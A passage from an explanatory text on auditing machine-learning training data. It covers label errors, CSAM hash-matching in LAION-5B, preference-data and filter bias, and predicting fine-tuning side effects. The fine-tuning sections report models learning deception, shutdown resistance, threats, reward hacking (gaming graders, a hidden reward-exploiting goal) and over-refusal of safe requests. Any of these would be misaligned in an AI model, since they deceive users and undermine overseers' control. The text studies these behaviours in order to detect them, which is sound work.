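Northcutt and colleagues could measure how many of the labels flagged by confident learning were wrong, but not how many wrong labels it missed. Larson and Leach could measure both because people had checked every page. In the test portion of their benchmark, 11.8% of the labels were wrong or doubtful. They tried confident learning with 11 models, and its estimates of that figure ranged from 2.0% to 6.0%. The pages it flagged included only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong or doubtful labels.

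The method assumes that most errors are rare and haphazard, so that a model learns the correct rule and its predictions differ from the wrong labels. But many of the errors in this benchmark were consistent. Nobody had published definitions of the categories, and of the documents labeled as letters that reviewers moved to another category, 84% were memos. A model trained on these labels learns to classify such memos as letters, so the method does not flag them.

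One page is a placeholder with a notice that the image is not available online, and it belongs in none of the 16 categories. The test portion contains 54 copies of it, 43 of them labeled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for every copy. Comparing the predictions with the labels would therefore flag the other 11 copies but not these 43, which are also mislabeled.

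A more accurate model doesn't necessarily find more of the bad labels. The most accurate of the 11 models found the smallest share of them. Northcutt and colleagues had also found that larger models were more likely than smaller ones to reproduce wrong labels. This probably also helps explain the high scores on Larson and Leach's benchmark. The best published system matched 98.8% of the labels in the test portion, but 1,166 of the 40,000 pages there clearly belonged in another category, so a model that sorted those pages correctly could match at most 97.1%.

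Confident learning was still useful for deciding which pages to read first. Depending on the model, 40% to 57% of the flagged pages had a bad label, compared with 11.8% of pages chosen at random. A reader with limited time would therefore find three to five times as many errors by starting with the flagged pages, but it would be a mistake to treat the unflagged pages as clean.

A more dangerous failure could occur with the invented X-ray dataset. Suppose the ranking model has learned the shortcut and gives every patient at hospital A an 80% chance of pneumonia and every patient at hospital B a 20% chance. The 1,000 healthy patients at A and the 1,000 sick patients at B would then have the most suspicious labels, with a margin of −0.60, even if every label was correct. If the company deleted these 2,000 records, every remaining patient at A would be sick and every remaining patient at B would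 be healthy, so the hospital alone would predict the diagnosis perfectly. Testing for shortcuts should therefore come before any automatic cleaning of labels.

### Matching images against a list

LAION-5B is a collection of more than 5.85 billion links to images on the public web. The German nonprofit LAION published it with its own filters for illegal content, and developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In 2023, a researcher noticed suspicious keywords in a public dataset and tipped off David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, according to Fortune (2023). Thiel then searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) for *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*.

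Inspectors could not search for child sexual abuse images by viewing a random sample, because possessing such images is a crime for almost everyone and they were extremely rare in the dataset. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that the search found 3,226 suspected cases, of which outside experts validated 1,008. If there were no others, an inspector would have had to view about 5.4 million random images for a 95% chance of seeing one.

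Thiel instead compared hashes, or fingerprints, of the images with those of abuse images authorities already knew about. A cryptographic hash identifies only exact copies of a file, because changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash. A perceptual hash describes how an image looks, so it still matches after someone resizes or compresses the picture. Neither can recognize an image that isn't on the list of known ones. To look for new material, Thiel also used classifiers and searched for images similar to the known ones, but these methods give weaker evidence that needs confirmation.

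LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023. In August 2024, it published a cleaned version, which LAION (2024) described as free of "known links to suspected CSAM". It identified these links using lists of hashes and links from child protection organizations in Britain and Canada. LAION removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from the Stanford study, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse*. LAION rightly limited its claim to "known" links, because an image that matches nothing on the lists may still be abusive.

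An outside audit had also led to the withdrawal of an earlier dataset, Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures, as Birhane (2021) describes in *Automating Ambiguity*. In both cases, the inspection came only after release.

In 2025, Amazon reported finding hundreds of thousands of suspected child sexual abuse images in data it had gathered for AI training, and it removed them before training, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026). Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society puts the number at about 380,000 for the first half of the year, all matches with known images. This may be too high, because Amazon admits that it tends to over-report, according to NewsX. Child safety officials complained that Amazon had not told them where the images came from, which makes it harder to find the victims. A search like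 this is much more useful if the team has kept track of where each record came from.

The same approach, with the training set as the list, can find test records that also appear in the training data, which let a model score well by remembering them. Larson and Leach found that ordinary perceptual hashing didn't suit their scanned pages, because two scans of one page can differ too much. Instead, they used software to pick the ten most similar training pages for each test page and compared details of the images and text. By this measure, 35.2% of the test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data, such as the same form filled in differently. On pairs that the researchers had judged by hand, the search made no false matches and found 82.9% of the true ones, so the real share is probably higher.

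### Checking what people preferred

Developers of chatbots also rely on preference data. Each record contains a prompt, two replies and a label showing which reply an annotator preferred. Training then makes the model more likely to produce replies like the preferred ones. Developers have used one such dataset, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless, to train more than 200 models. For its harmlessness portion, crowdworkers working without a definition of harm tried to provoke a model into saying something harmful and then compared two of its replies.

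Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of the preferred replies in this portion, a random 10%. They rated a reply as acceptable if the model declined for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Only 11.8% met this standard. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and annotators had apparently chosen them because the alternative was worse.

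Random inspection works best for faults this common. With 4,200 records, the margin of error on the 43.7% is about 1.5 percentage points. The raters' judgment is a bigger source of uncertainty, because the researchers did the rating themselves and only one person rated each reply.

The labels in this dataset may be correct even where the preferred reply is harmful. An annotator who has to choose between two harmful replies and picks the milder one has followed the instructions. Problems arise when a developer treats "preferred" as "good", for example by training a model to imitate the preferred replies. Each label records only a comparison, so the dataset can suit one use and not another.

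Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small, older models on the data, first to imitate the preferred replies and then to learn from the comparisons. GPT-2 refused almost nothing when trained only on the helpfulness portion. When trained on the full dataset, it refused 61% of unsafe requests but also 34% of safe ones. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of its replies, up from 0.1%, and some of these apologies were for not understanding the question.

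The refusal rate for safe prompts also varied with the group mentioned, from 20% for "older" to 92% for "African American". The researchers suspected that the model had linked some groups with harm, because words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmlessness portion. When they removed every record whose prompt contained one of 50 such words, GPT-2's refusals of safe requests fell to 23%. But its refusals of unsafe requests also fell, to 49%, so the model may have become less cautious overall. Another of the three models refused slightly more safe requests after the removal. The researchers' explanation is plausible, but this test only partly supports it.

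The UltraFeedback dataset had a simpler fault. Its preferences came from written critiques and numerical scores that a language model had given to chatbot replies. In November 2023, Argilla, which makes software for reviewing data, sorted the records by score and browsed the highest ones. Some replies with a score of 10, the maximum, had scathing critiques. According to the bug report, dvsrepo's *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* (2023), the error affected the replies with the lowest scores, so the worst replies had ended up with the best score. Argilla traced the problem to about 2,000 cases, and some of the same mismatches appeared in a version of the data prepared for training the chatbot Zephyr.

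An automated check of the permitted range would have passed all of these scores, since 10 is a valid value. The team found the fault by looking at extreme values and comparing two fields that should have agreed. These checks take little enough effort to run on almost any dataset. Even if the scores were correct, the data would still reflect a choice of values. *Helpful or Safe?*, a later audit, notes that a widely used version of UltraFeedback reduces four ratings to a single verdict for each pair, so when helpfulness conflicts with safety, the label has to favor one of them.

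### Wrongly discarded text

A search for rare faults can easily flag more good records than bad ones. Suppose 1,000 of 10 million documents are harmful, and a filter catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the rest. It will remove 900 harmful documents and almost 100,000 harmless ones. Losing 1% of the text may not matter much if the losses are spread evenly, but they are usually concentrated in some kinds of text more than others.

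The makers of C4 deleted every web page that contained any word from a list of obscene and offensive terms, originally compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) reconstructed the set of roughly 30 million deleted documents. They grouped a random 100,000 of these by topic, and only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics.

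The researchers also used a program to estimate the dialect of each document. The word list had removed 42% of the documents classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English. In the finished dataset, 0.07% of the documents were classified as African American English. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using such lists.

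Newer filters use trained models instead of word lists, but many have a similar bias. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 of these filters on web text and found that 13 were more likely to remove text in African American Language than text in mainstream White English.

Both teams identified the dialect with the same program, which was developed on tweets, so their measurements depend on its accuracy. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American Language to check its output on C4. The speakers found features of the dialect in only 45% of the documents to which the program gave a 50% to 60% probability of being in it, and in 23% of those with a probability above 90%. Many of the others were lists of search terms or names of rappers. Some of the 42% that the word list removed may therefore have been junk. The gap between 42% and 6.2% is probably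 partly real, but it isn't an exact measure of how much speakers of the dialect lost.

Filters can remove acceptable text and still miss inappropriate text. The native speakers judged 28.9% of the dialect texts that remained in C4 inappropriate for a language model to produce, although they often disagreed with one another. Some writers had evaded the word list by misspelling swear words or replacing letters with asterisks.

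*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared four filters with human judgment. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters had flagged. The researchers had deliberately included many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so this figure does not apply to web text in general. In a much larger set of sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a list of sexual terms had flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. All four filters also let through nearly 3,000 sentences that a separate safety model classified as toxic or demeaning.

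Random inspection is better at finding wrongly rejected documents than poisoned ones, because rejected documents are easy to sample and mistakes among them are often common. If 30% of the rejected documents are sound, a reader will almost certainly find several in a sample of 20. Someone who speaks the documents' dialect or knows their subject should read them. Dodge and colleagues accordingly want dataset makers to document what they excluded as well as what they kept.

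Developers of large models rarely publish details of how they filter training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) notes that several had mentioned filtering harmful content from their training text, but none had specified what they removed, how much, or how they judged success. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists duplicates, sexual content and personal information among the things its developers filtered out, but its description of this filtering gives no rate of wrongly removed text.

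Sometimes a team can repair a record instead of throwing it away. Larson and Leach found sensitive personal data in 15,956 of their scanned pages, including 2,342 US Social Security numbers. To protect the people in the documents, they replaced each detail with an invented one in a similar format and typeface. On 445 résumés, a classifier made the same prediction before and after the replacement.

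## Predicting what a model will learn from fine-tuning data

A team can read every record in a dataset, find nothing wrong, and still be surprised by what a model learns. The best-known cases come from fine-tuning, the further training of a working model on a smaller dataset. Suppose the company with the pneumonia X-rays fine-tunes a general chatbot on 1,000 patients' questions about their X-ray reports, each with a good answer. The company expects the chatbot to get better at explaining X-ray reports. If the chatbot also starts to praise people's bad investment plans, that is a side effect, a change in behavior outside the subject of the training data.

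Side effects can be harder to notice than shortcuts. A shortcut causes mistakes in the task itself, so a test at a third hospital may reveal it. But the company has no obvious reason to check what investment advice its X-ray report chatbot gives.

### Insecure code and bird names

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples in which an assistant responded to coding requests with code that had security holes and did not mention them. The trained models then behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call such a model misaligned, meaning it acts against the intentions of its developers or users. Qureshi, introducing an interview with Owain Evans, whose team did this work, gives examples of what models did after small changes to their training data. They suggested stealing cargo from ships, put Hitler's cabinet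 on the guest list for a historical dinner party, and wrote a story in which a time traveler murders the infant Einstein.

The essay *emergent misalignment and emergent alignment* describes a second dataset in which the user explicitly asked for insecure code for educational purposes, such as teaching a class on security. Models trained on it did not become broadly misaligned, probably because a model learns what kind of assistant would give such a reply. An assistant that adds security holes to code without telling anyone seems malicious, while one that supplies them for a class seems helpful.

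This makes it hard to predict side effects by inspecting records one at a time. A program that scans code for security holes would flag both datasets, although only one has the side effect. A scan can also find nothing wrong with data that has a side effect. In another experiment by Betley and colleagues, training on outdated bird names led a model to act as if it were living in the 19th century.

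Pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, can also cause side effects. *Alignment Pretraining* tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about AI. Adding documents about AI systems that behave well cut the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, while adding documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. Fine-tuning datasets are easier to study because they are small enough to test one at a time.

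### Business training in Claude Opus 4.7

At least one side effect has reached a commercial product. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 some training in business skills and in resisting manipulation by other AI agents. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Claude Opus 4.8, this training inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior, including dishonesty. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) say that the data looked ordinary and that the problem came to light after deployment.

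Anthropic attributes the discovery to its practice of monitoring how different kinds of training affect a model's alignment. The system card describes one such check for Opus 4.8. During training, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand records of the model's behavior, had Opus 4.7 summarize them and rate how concerning each one was, and had researchers read summaries and related records. In roughly 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 had speculated about how to satisfy its grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. This kind of review examines the model's behavior on its training tasks rather than the tasks themselves, so it can only start once training has begun.

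Anthropic removed the business training for Opus 4.8, and this had a price. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, a model runs a vending machine business for a year, starting with $500. The two versions finished with these balances:

| Effort setting | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Maximum | $10,937 | $2,992 |

Opus 4.8 fell for scams more often and negotiated worse deals, but Andon Labs found no clear cases of the concerning behavior it had seen in other recent models. Anthropic says it is working on training that would restore the business skills without the dishonesty.

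The comparison is only a rough guide to what the business training did, because the two versions also differ in other ways. Training the same model with and without that data would isolate its effect. Some of the lost profit may also have depended on dishonesty, in which case Anthropic would not want to recover all of it.

Requirements testing would probably have missed this problem. If the requirement was that the data make the model better at business, the data seems to have met it.

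### Guessing side effects by reading the data

Ye and colleagues tested whether 25 machine learning researchers could predict the side effects of fine-tuning from the data. Ye's team chose 64 small datasets that they already knew had side effects, eight for each of eight behaviors. The behaviors included resisting shutdown, threatening the user, acting distressed and talking like someone from the 19th century. In one example, the records are everyday questions and answers, but a model trained on them apologizes repeatedly when criticized.

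Each participant read eight of these datasets and, for each one, picked the behavior they thought it would cause from the list of eight. They saw ten training examples at first and could open all 150. A ninth dataset, in which the behavior was obvious, served as an attention check. Four people failed it, which left 21 participants and 168 predictions.

After the study, the researchers realized that many of the datasets caused more than one of the eight behaviors. They therefore accepted any behavior a dataset caused as a correct answer, not just the one they had selected it for. This made the test much easier, since a random guess would now be right half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the same test.

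| What counts as correct | Random guess | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behavior the dataset causes | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Only the behavior it was selected for | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

By the stricter standard, the researchers got about 35 of the 168 predictions right, slightly better than the 21 expected from guessing. They seemed to know how hard the task was. They described most of their answers as educated guesses, and their accuracy rose with their stated confidence.

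GPT-5.6 Sol's 57% under the stricter standard is better evidence that it can do the task than its 86% under the looser one. When the model did not name the behavior a dataset was selected for, its answer was usually "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets caused. That answer accounts for most of the 29-point difference. Someone who gave it for every dataset without reading any would be right about 67% of the time under the looser standard, which is more often than the researchers were. Under the stricter standard, the same answer would be right only 12.5% of the time, because only eight of the 64 datasets were selected for that behavior. The researchers scored 21% under the stricter standard, far below the model's 57%.

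The researchers did worse on datasets that were also hard for language models, and on those that looked more like ordinary training data. Adding a human reader to an automated one may therefore catch fewer extra side effects than a team would hope. Using a larger model may not help either, because larger models were not always better at the task.

The study was easier than real work because every dataset had a side effect and the answer was always on a list of eight, whereas a developer does not know whether there is anything to find. It was harder in another way, because Ye and colleagues had deliberately looked for datasets with surprising side effects. Most fine-tuning data may therefore be more predictable.

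### Adding the data's average to an untrained model

Wang's team tried to predict side effects from what happens inside a model when it processes the data. A language model passes text through a series of layers, and each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, used these lists in four steps:

1. Run each training example through the model, without training it, and save the list of numbers that each layer produces at the end of the example.
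2. Average the saved lists, separately for each layer.
3. Ask the model a test question, such as "What is your favorite animal?", and add the average to the numbers in each layer while it answers.
4. Measure how often the answers show the behavior in question.

In symbols, for layer l and n training examples,

$$\bar{h}^{(l)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{(l)}, \qquad \tilde{a}^{(l)} = a^{(l)} + \alpha\,\bar{h}^{(l)}$$

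Here hᵢ is the list of numbers for training example i, and a is the list for the test question. The scaling factor α determines how strongly the data influences the answer. Suppose a layer had only two numbers and the training examples averaged (2, 0). If the test question produced (1, 3) and α was 0.5, the model would continue from (2, 3).

The average should contain traces of whatever the examples have in common, including patterns too faint for a reader to notice. If adding the average makes the model name pandas more often, training on the data might do the same.

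Wang and colleagues tested the method on datasets that shift a model's preferences even though the examples seem unrelated to them. These are the results for the model Qwen3-14B, as the percentage of answers that named the favored item:

| Favored item | Before training | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
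| New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |

The predictions for pandas and the UK were close. For Reagan, the method correctly predicted an increase but missed most of it. For New York, it predicted an increase, but the actual figure fell sharply. Training on ordinary data also lowered the New York figure, to 0.8%, so the drop probably had little to do with the hidden preference. The method may have missed the drop because it adds a fixed average and does not imitate the other effects of training.

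Two simpler screens, a keyword search and a content check by OpenAI's GPT-4o, detected nothing in any of the four datasets. But people and language models had already filtered the datasets by keyword and meaning so that the examples would seem unrelated to the favored item, so similar screens were bound to do badly on what was left. The result shows that such hidden preferences can survive screening, but not how often these screens would miss side effects in ordinary data. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) likewise found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

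A bigger weakness is the choice of α. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result as their prediction, but a team that has not yet trained the model cannot know which result is best. The choice can change the prediction a great deal. In a separate test on Reagan, which used the average of 32 training examples, the predicted rate at which the model would name him was 18.8% with α at 1, 21.4% with α at 2, and 3.2% with α at 3. A team that chose 3 would have expected the model to name Reagan less often after training, but it named him almost every time.

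Large values of α make the model produce nonsense, so a team could at least rule those out. A fair test would choose α on some datasets with known results and then apply it unchanged to new ones. Without such a test, the near miss on pandas is weak evidence that the method can predict the size of an effect. The evidence that it can predict the direction is somewhat better, because in the Reagan test the prediction rose at both α = 1 and α = 2, with as few as four examples.

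The safety results are also hard to interpret. Before training, Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 40.75% of the test prompts. Training on insecure code raised this to 45.40%, but training on secure code raised it to 47.85%. The method predicted about 45% for both. It correctly predicted an increase, but the test provides little evidence about whether it can recognize what made Betley's dataset harmful, since the harmless version raised the rate slightly more.

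### Looking for traits and concepts

*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen and colleagues, describes a related method for particular traits, such as flattery. A persona vector is the difference between a model's average internal representations for replies that show the trait and for replies that do not. A team can then measure how far its training examples lie in the direction of that vector. Changes in a model's personality after fine-tuning were strongly correlated with shifts along these vectors, and the method could flag both whole datasets and single records before fine-tuning.

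Measuring one named trait is more specific than adding the average of all the data, but someone has to think of the trait first. For example, the company couldn't use a vector for flattery to predict whether its chatbot will start to resist shutdown.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) searched for traits in preference data, which pairs preferred replies with rejected ones, without choosing the traits in advance. They used a sparse autoencoder to break down a model's internal representations into many separate features, which often correspond to recognizable concepts such as bold text or refusing a request. They grouped related features and looked for groups that were more active in the preferred replies than in the rejected ones. Training should make the model produce more of whatever is more common in the preferred replies.

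They tested this on Dolci, a public dataset, by predicting which features would increase or decrease, then training Llama-3.1-8B and comparing its replies before and after. When they started from features of the replies and looked for where in the dataset the preferences favored them, their predictions explained 90% of the variation in the actual changes (an R² of 0.9). When they started from particular kinds of prompt, their predictions explained 58%. The second task is harder because a kind of prompt often makes up only about 0.1% of the data, too little to visibly affect the model.

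These are the best numerical predictions in any of the studies here, but they address an easier problem. The researchers measured the changes on prompts from Dolci itself, so the figures mostly show that a model learns what its training data rewards. Training on insecure code is troubling because it changes the model's behavior in conversations unlike anything in the data.

The method still found problems that the dataset's makers presumably did not want. In some records, the preferred reply complied with an unsafe request. The researchers expected this to weaken the model's safeguards, and the trained model was indeed worse at resisting harmful requests on standard safety tests. They also found records that rewarded agreeing with users' dubious ideas about physics, writing questionable fan fiction, recognizing which benchmark a question came from, and adding web links to replies on sensitive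 topics. The links were almost always made up. All four behaviors increased after training.

Correcting these behaviors was harder than finding them. One approach lowers the reward for a reply in proportion to how strongly the reply shows an unwanted concept, and it can be reversed to strengthen a wanted one. It fairly consistently restored and even improved the model's refusals of harmful requests. But among the four narrower behaviors, the best available correction produced a statistically reliable improvement only for the made-up links.

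Bhalla and colleagues deleted the records that matched patterns typical of fan fiction, but training still increased the behavior somewhat. They then found many more similar records in the data for an earlier stage of training. They think the model had already learned the behavior there, and that other, more acceptable fiction in the preference data strengthened it again. Concepts also overlap in the model, so correcting one affects others. When the researchers tried to reduce bold text, for example, tables and emojis often declined too.

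*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray et al., 2026) works in the opposite direction, from strange behavior in a finished model back to the training data. Developers assemble this data from many chunks, each made for one purpose, and a model can learn accidental features of a chunk along with the intended behavior. By tracing behavior back, a team can find which chunk to repair, but only after the model has learned the wrong thing.

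### Forecasting misbehavior

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic test of prediction so far. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). This gave them more than 5,000 questions about whether training a particular model on a particular dataset would significantly increase one kind of misbehavior, by more than harmless training does.

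They measured each kind of misbehavior with 200 multiple-choice questions. In one, a user proposes putting all their savings into high-risk investments, and the sycophantic answer is to call this an excellent strategy. To make the test realistic, they held back the five most capable models and some of the datasets, so a forecaster had to predict how new data would affect a model stronger than any it had seen. The correct answer was yes for about 22% of the forecaster's test questions.

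Leading language models did badly when asked directly for a forecast. They read a description of the model, sample questions about the misbehavior and 100 training examples. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, reached an AUC of 0.653, where 0.5 is chance. On a version of the test with equal numbers of yes and no answers, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time. Models scored below chance when forecasting their own behavior.

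This doesn't necessarily contradict the success of GPT-5.6 Sol in the study by Ye and colleagues, because the tasks differ. In that study, every dataset had a side effect and the model only had to choose it from a list. Here it had to decide whether there would be a side effect at all and whether it would be large enough to count, as a developer with a new dataset must.

Chen and colleagues got better results by splitting the problem into four numbers:

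- **Base rate:** how often this kind of misbehavior had appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs.
- **Push:** how strongly and consistently the data encourages this misbehavior, as rated by a language model that searches the dataset and writes a report on it.
- **Breadth:** the highest push rating the dataset receives for any of the 16 kinds.
- **Starting point:** how often the model already chooses the bad option before training.

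A logistic regression, fitted to the earlier runs, combines the four numbers x₁ to x₄ into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3 + w_4x_4)}}$$

Of the two ratings of the data, the fitted regression relied almost entirely on breadth. The system is therefore better understood as predicting that a dataset will make a model worse in general than as predicting exactly how. This fits the finding that insecure code, a narrow fault in the training data, led to many kinds of bad behavior.

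The system reached an AUC of 0.801 and was right 69.7% of the time on the balanced test. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), was 0.134. Always forecasting 22% would score about 0.22 × 0.78 = 0.17, so this is a modest improvement.

An accuracy of 70% is too low to accept or reject a dataset on the forecast alone. Suppose the system is equally accurate whether the answer is yes or no, and the answer is yes for 22 of 100 questions. It would correctly flag about 15 of the 22 and wrongly flag about 23 of the other 78. Most flags would be wrong, and it would miss about seven real problems. A team could reasonably use such a forecast to decide which datasets to examine more closely, but not which to skip.

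The benchmark's data also differs from what a careful developer would collect. Many of its datasets contain only examples written to show one kind of misbehavior and get past a safety monitor. In others, Chen and colleagues mixed such examples into real training data, at 10% to 50% of the total. Accidental faults are often rarer, as with the kinds of prompt that made up 0.1% of Dolci.

The researchers also used the ratings to remove suspicious records from UltraChat, a real dataset of conversations. In most cases, models trained on the cleaned data chose fewer bad options in the multiple-choice test, but in an audit based on simulated conversations they showed little advantage over models trained on all the data. The multiple-choice test is only a stand-in for how a model behaves with users.

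### Auditing a model together with its data

Predicting what a model will learn is harder when only the training data is available. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, describes an experiment in which auditors also had a trained model. The researchers had trained it to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its replies. Four teams, who did not know about the goal, looked for anything concerning. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and search its training data found the goal. The fourth team could only chat with the model and did not find it.

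Access to the training data seems to have helped, since searching it was one of the techniques that the successful teams used. But the fourth team, which failed, lacked access to both the data and the model's internals, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the data alone contributed, and one failure is weak evidence. The training data also contained documents that a search could find, describing the flaws the model had learned to exploit. Searching for suspicious text would be much less useful if the data consisted of bird names or everyday questions.

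A trained model's behavior gives auditors ideas about what to look for in the data. If the model flatters users, auditors can search for flattery in the preferred replies. A developer can get these ideas before the main training run by training a trial model.

### Training a trial model first

In a trial, the company would fine-tune a small, cheap model on its 1,000 questions about X-ray reports and compare the model's answers to a set of unrelated questions before and after training. This doesn't require a theory of why the data might have a side effect, so it can reveal effects that no one reading the data would suspect, such as a preference for pandas.

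Prediction is faster than fine-tuning, but it saves little time on small datasets. On a single graphics processor, Wang and colleagues took about seven and a half minutes to predict the effect of the panda data on Qwen3-14B and 42 minutes to fine-tune the model. With only about half an hour to save, the company would do better to train the model and see what happens. For Gemma 3 12B, prediction took 12 minutes and fine-tuning took about two hours. Prediction is more useful when a team has thousands of datasets to compare or when training takes weeks.

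Whether a small model is a good stand-in for a large one depends on how often a dataset has the same side effects in both. Ye and colleagues tested this with 6,575 datasets that had side effects in Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. They fine-tuned five other models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on each dataset. Of these datasets, 72% caused the same behavior in all five models, and 82% caused it in the largest. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found that the choice of dataset affected the outcome more than the choice of model.

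The side effects that were hardest to predict also carried over to other models less often. A dataset's side effect appeared in all five other models 84% of the time when three language models had all guessed it correctly, and 53% of the time when all three had missed it. Testing on a stand-in model may therefore be least reliable for datasets whose side effects are also hard to predict from reading the data.

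Given these figures, a company that sees a side effect in a small model has good reason to expect one in a larger model. But the figures don't measure how often a side effect in the larger model would also appear in the small one. Without knowing that, the company can't conclude much from a small-model trial that finds no side effects. Ye and colleagues started from datasets that affected the small model, so their collection leaves out any dataset that affects only larger ones. Their largest model is also much smaller than the models that leading companies train.

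A trial can detect only behavior that someone tests for, and rare behavior takes many tests to find. In the interview that Qureshi introduces, Evans points out that misbehavior in one reply out of 1,000 would affect many people if a billion use the product. At that rate, the company would need to read about 3,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and many more to tell whether training had made the behavior more common.

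Chen and colleagues compared prediction with a form of trial. They gave a language model the results of fine-tuning weaker models on the same dataset and asked it for a forecast about a stronger one. Their system did better without seeing those results. But the comparison depends on how well the language model used the results, so it doesn't show that reading the data is better than testing it. Their system also relied on many earlier fine-tuning runs for its base rates and weights. A forecaster that combined the system's four numbers with the results of a trial might well do better than either.

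They also argue against the usual approach of training the full model, finding misbehavior and then training it away. Repeated corrections can teach a model to do well on the particular tests that developers use, and possibly to hide its misbehavior. A company can avoid this by training a small trial model first, then throwing it away and repairing the data.

A trial on one dataset may still mislead when the final model trains on many. The other data could weaken the effect or strengthen it, as the acceptable fiction may have done for the questionable fan fiction. The company could compare two trials on the full mixture, one with the new dataset and one without it. It should repeat both, because when Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the same model a second time, some datasets did not produce the same side effect.

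## Whether documentation makes people notice problems

A test for shortcuts or side effects only helps if somebody thinks to run it. Documentation might prompt people to look by making them write down facts about a dataset that they would otherwise not consider. Datasheets and data statements describe the data a team actually collected, whereas a requirements specification states what the data should be like.

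### Datasheets and data statements

A datasheet accompanies a dataset and answers standard questions about it. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their questions cover each stage of a dataset's life: motivation, composition, collection, processing and labeling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. They include how many records there are, whether any information is missing, whether the data contains errors or duplicates, how much the collectors were paid, and whether the people in the data consented.

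A dataset's makers answer the questions in its datasheet. Gebru and colleagues want them to read all the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans, and then to answer each group of questions at the matching stage. They worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers, and they expect teams to drop or adapt questions that don't fit.

A data statement does a similar job for language data. McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman (2024), in *Data Statements*, trace the idea to the way medical and social researchers describe the participants in their studies. The first version had nine elements, including why the makers chose these texts, which variety of the language they contain and who the speakers were. A developer who reads that all the speakers were young Californians might hesitate to use the data for elderly Scots. In May 2020, 38 practitioners from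 16 countries tried the form at an online workshop, and their comments shaped a second version. The workshop was meant to improve the form and train people to use it, not to test whether it exposes faults.

Such a document could expose a fault in two ways. The makers might discover it while looking up an answer, or a later user might read an answer and realize that the data doesn't suit their purpose. Neither is certain to happen with the company's X-rays, because no standard question is specifically about whether the hospital predicts the diagnosis. The company could truthfully write that it has 10,000 images from two hospitals, each with a yes-or-no label for pneumonia, without working out that the pneumonia rate is 80% in one hospital's images and 20% in the other's. But a radiologist who read that there were two hospitals might ask for the rates.

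### Engineers with and without a datasheet

In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) tested whether a datasheet helps people new to a dataset notice problems in it. She recruited 23 people who worked with machine learning or were studying it, with an average of 3.5 years of experience. Each received a fictional brief from a national jewelry chain that wanted software to detect faces in its stores and later to recognize repeat offenders and suspicious behavior.

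Each participant also received 171 photographs of faces, described as a random sample from a larger dataset, but Boyd had picked them from a public collection so that 71% appeared to show men and 89% appeared to show white people. A model trained on such photographs may make more mistakes on women and people who aren't white. The brief raised other ethical issues, including shoppers' privacy and the risk of punishing people for crimes they had not committed.

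Boyd randomly chose 11 of the participants to receive a datasheet as well. She had written it using the original collection's documentation and some invented details. In it she stated that the photographs came from a website whose users were mostly white and male, and that the people pictured might not have consented to publication.
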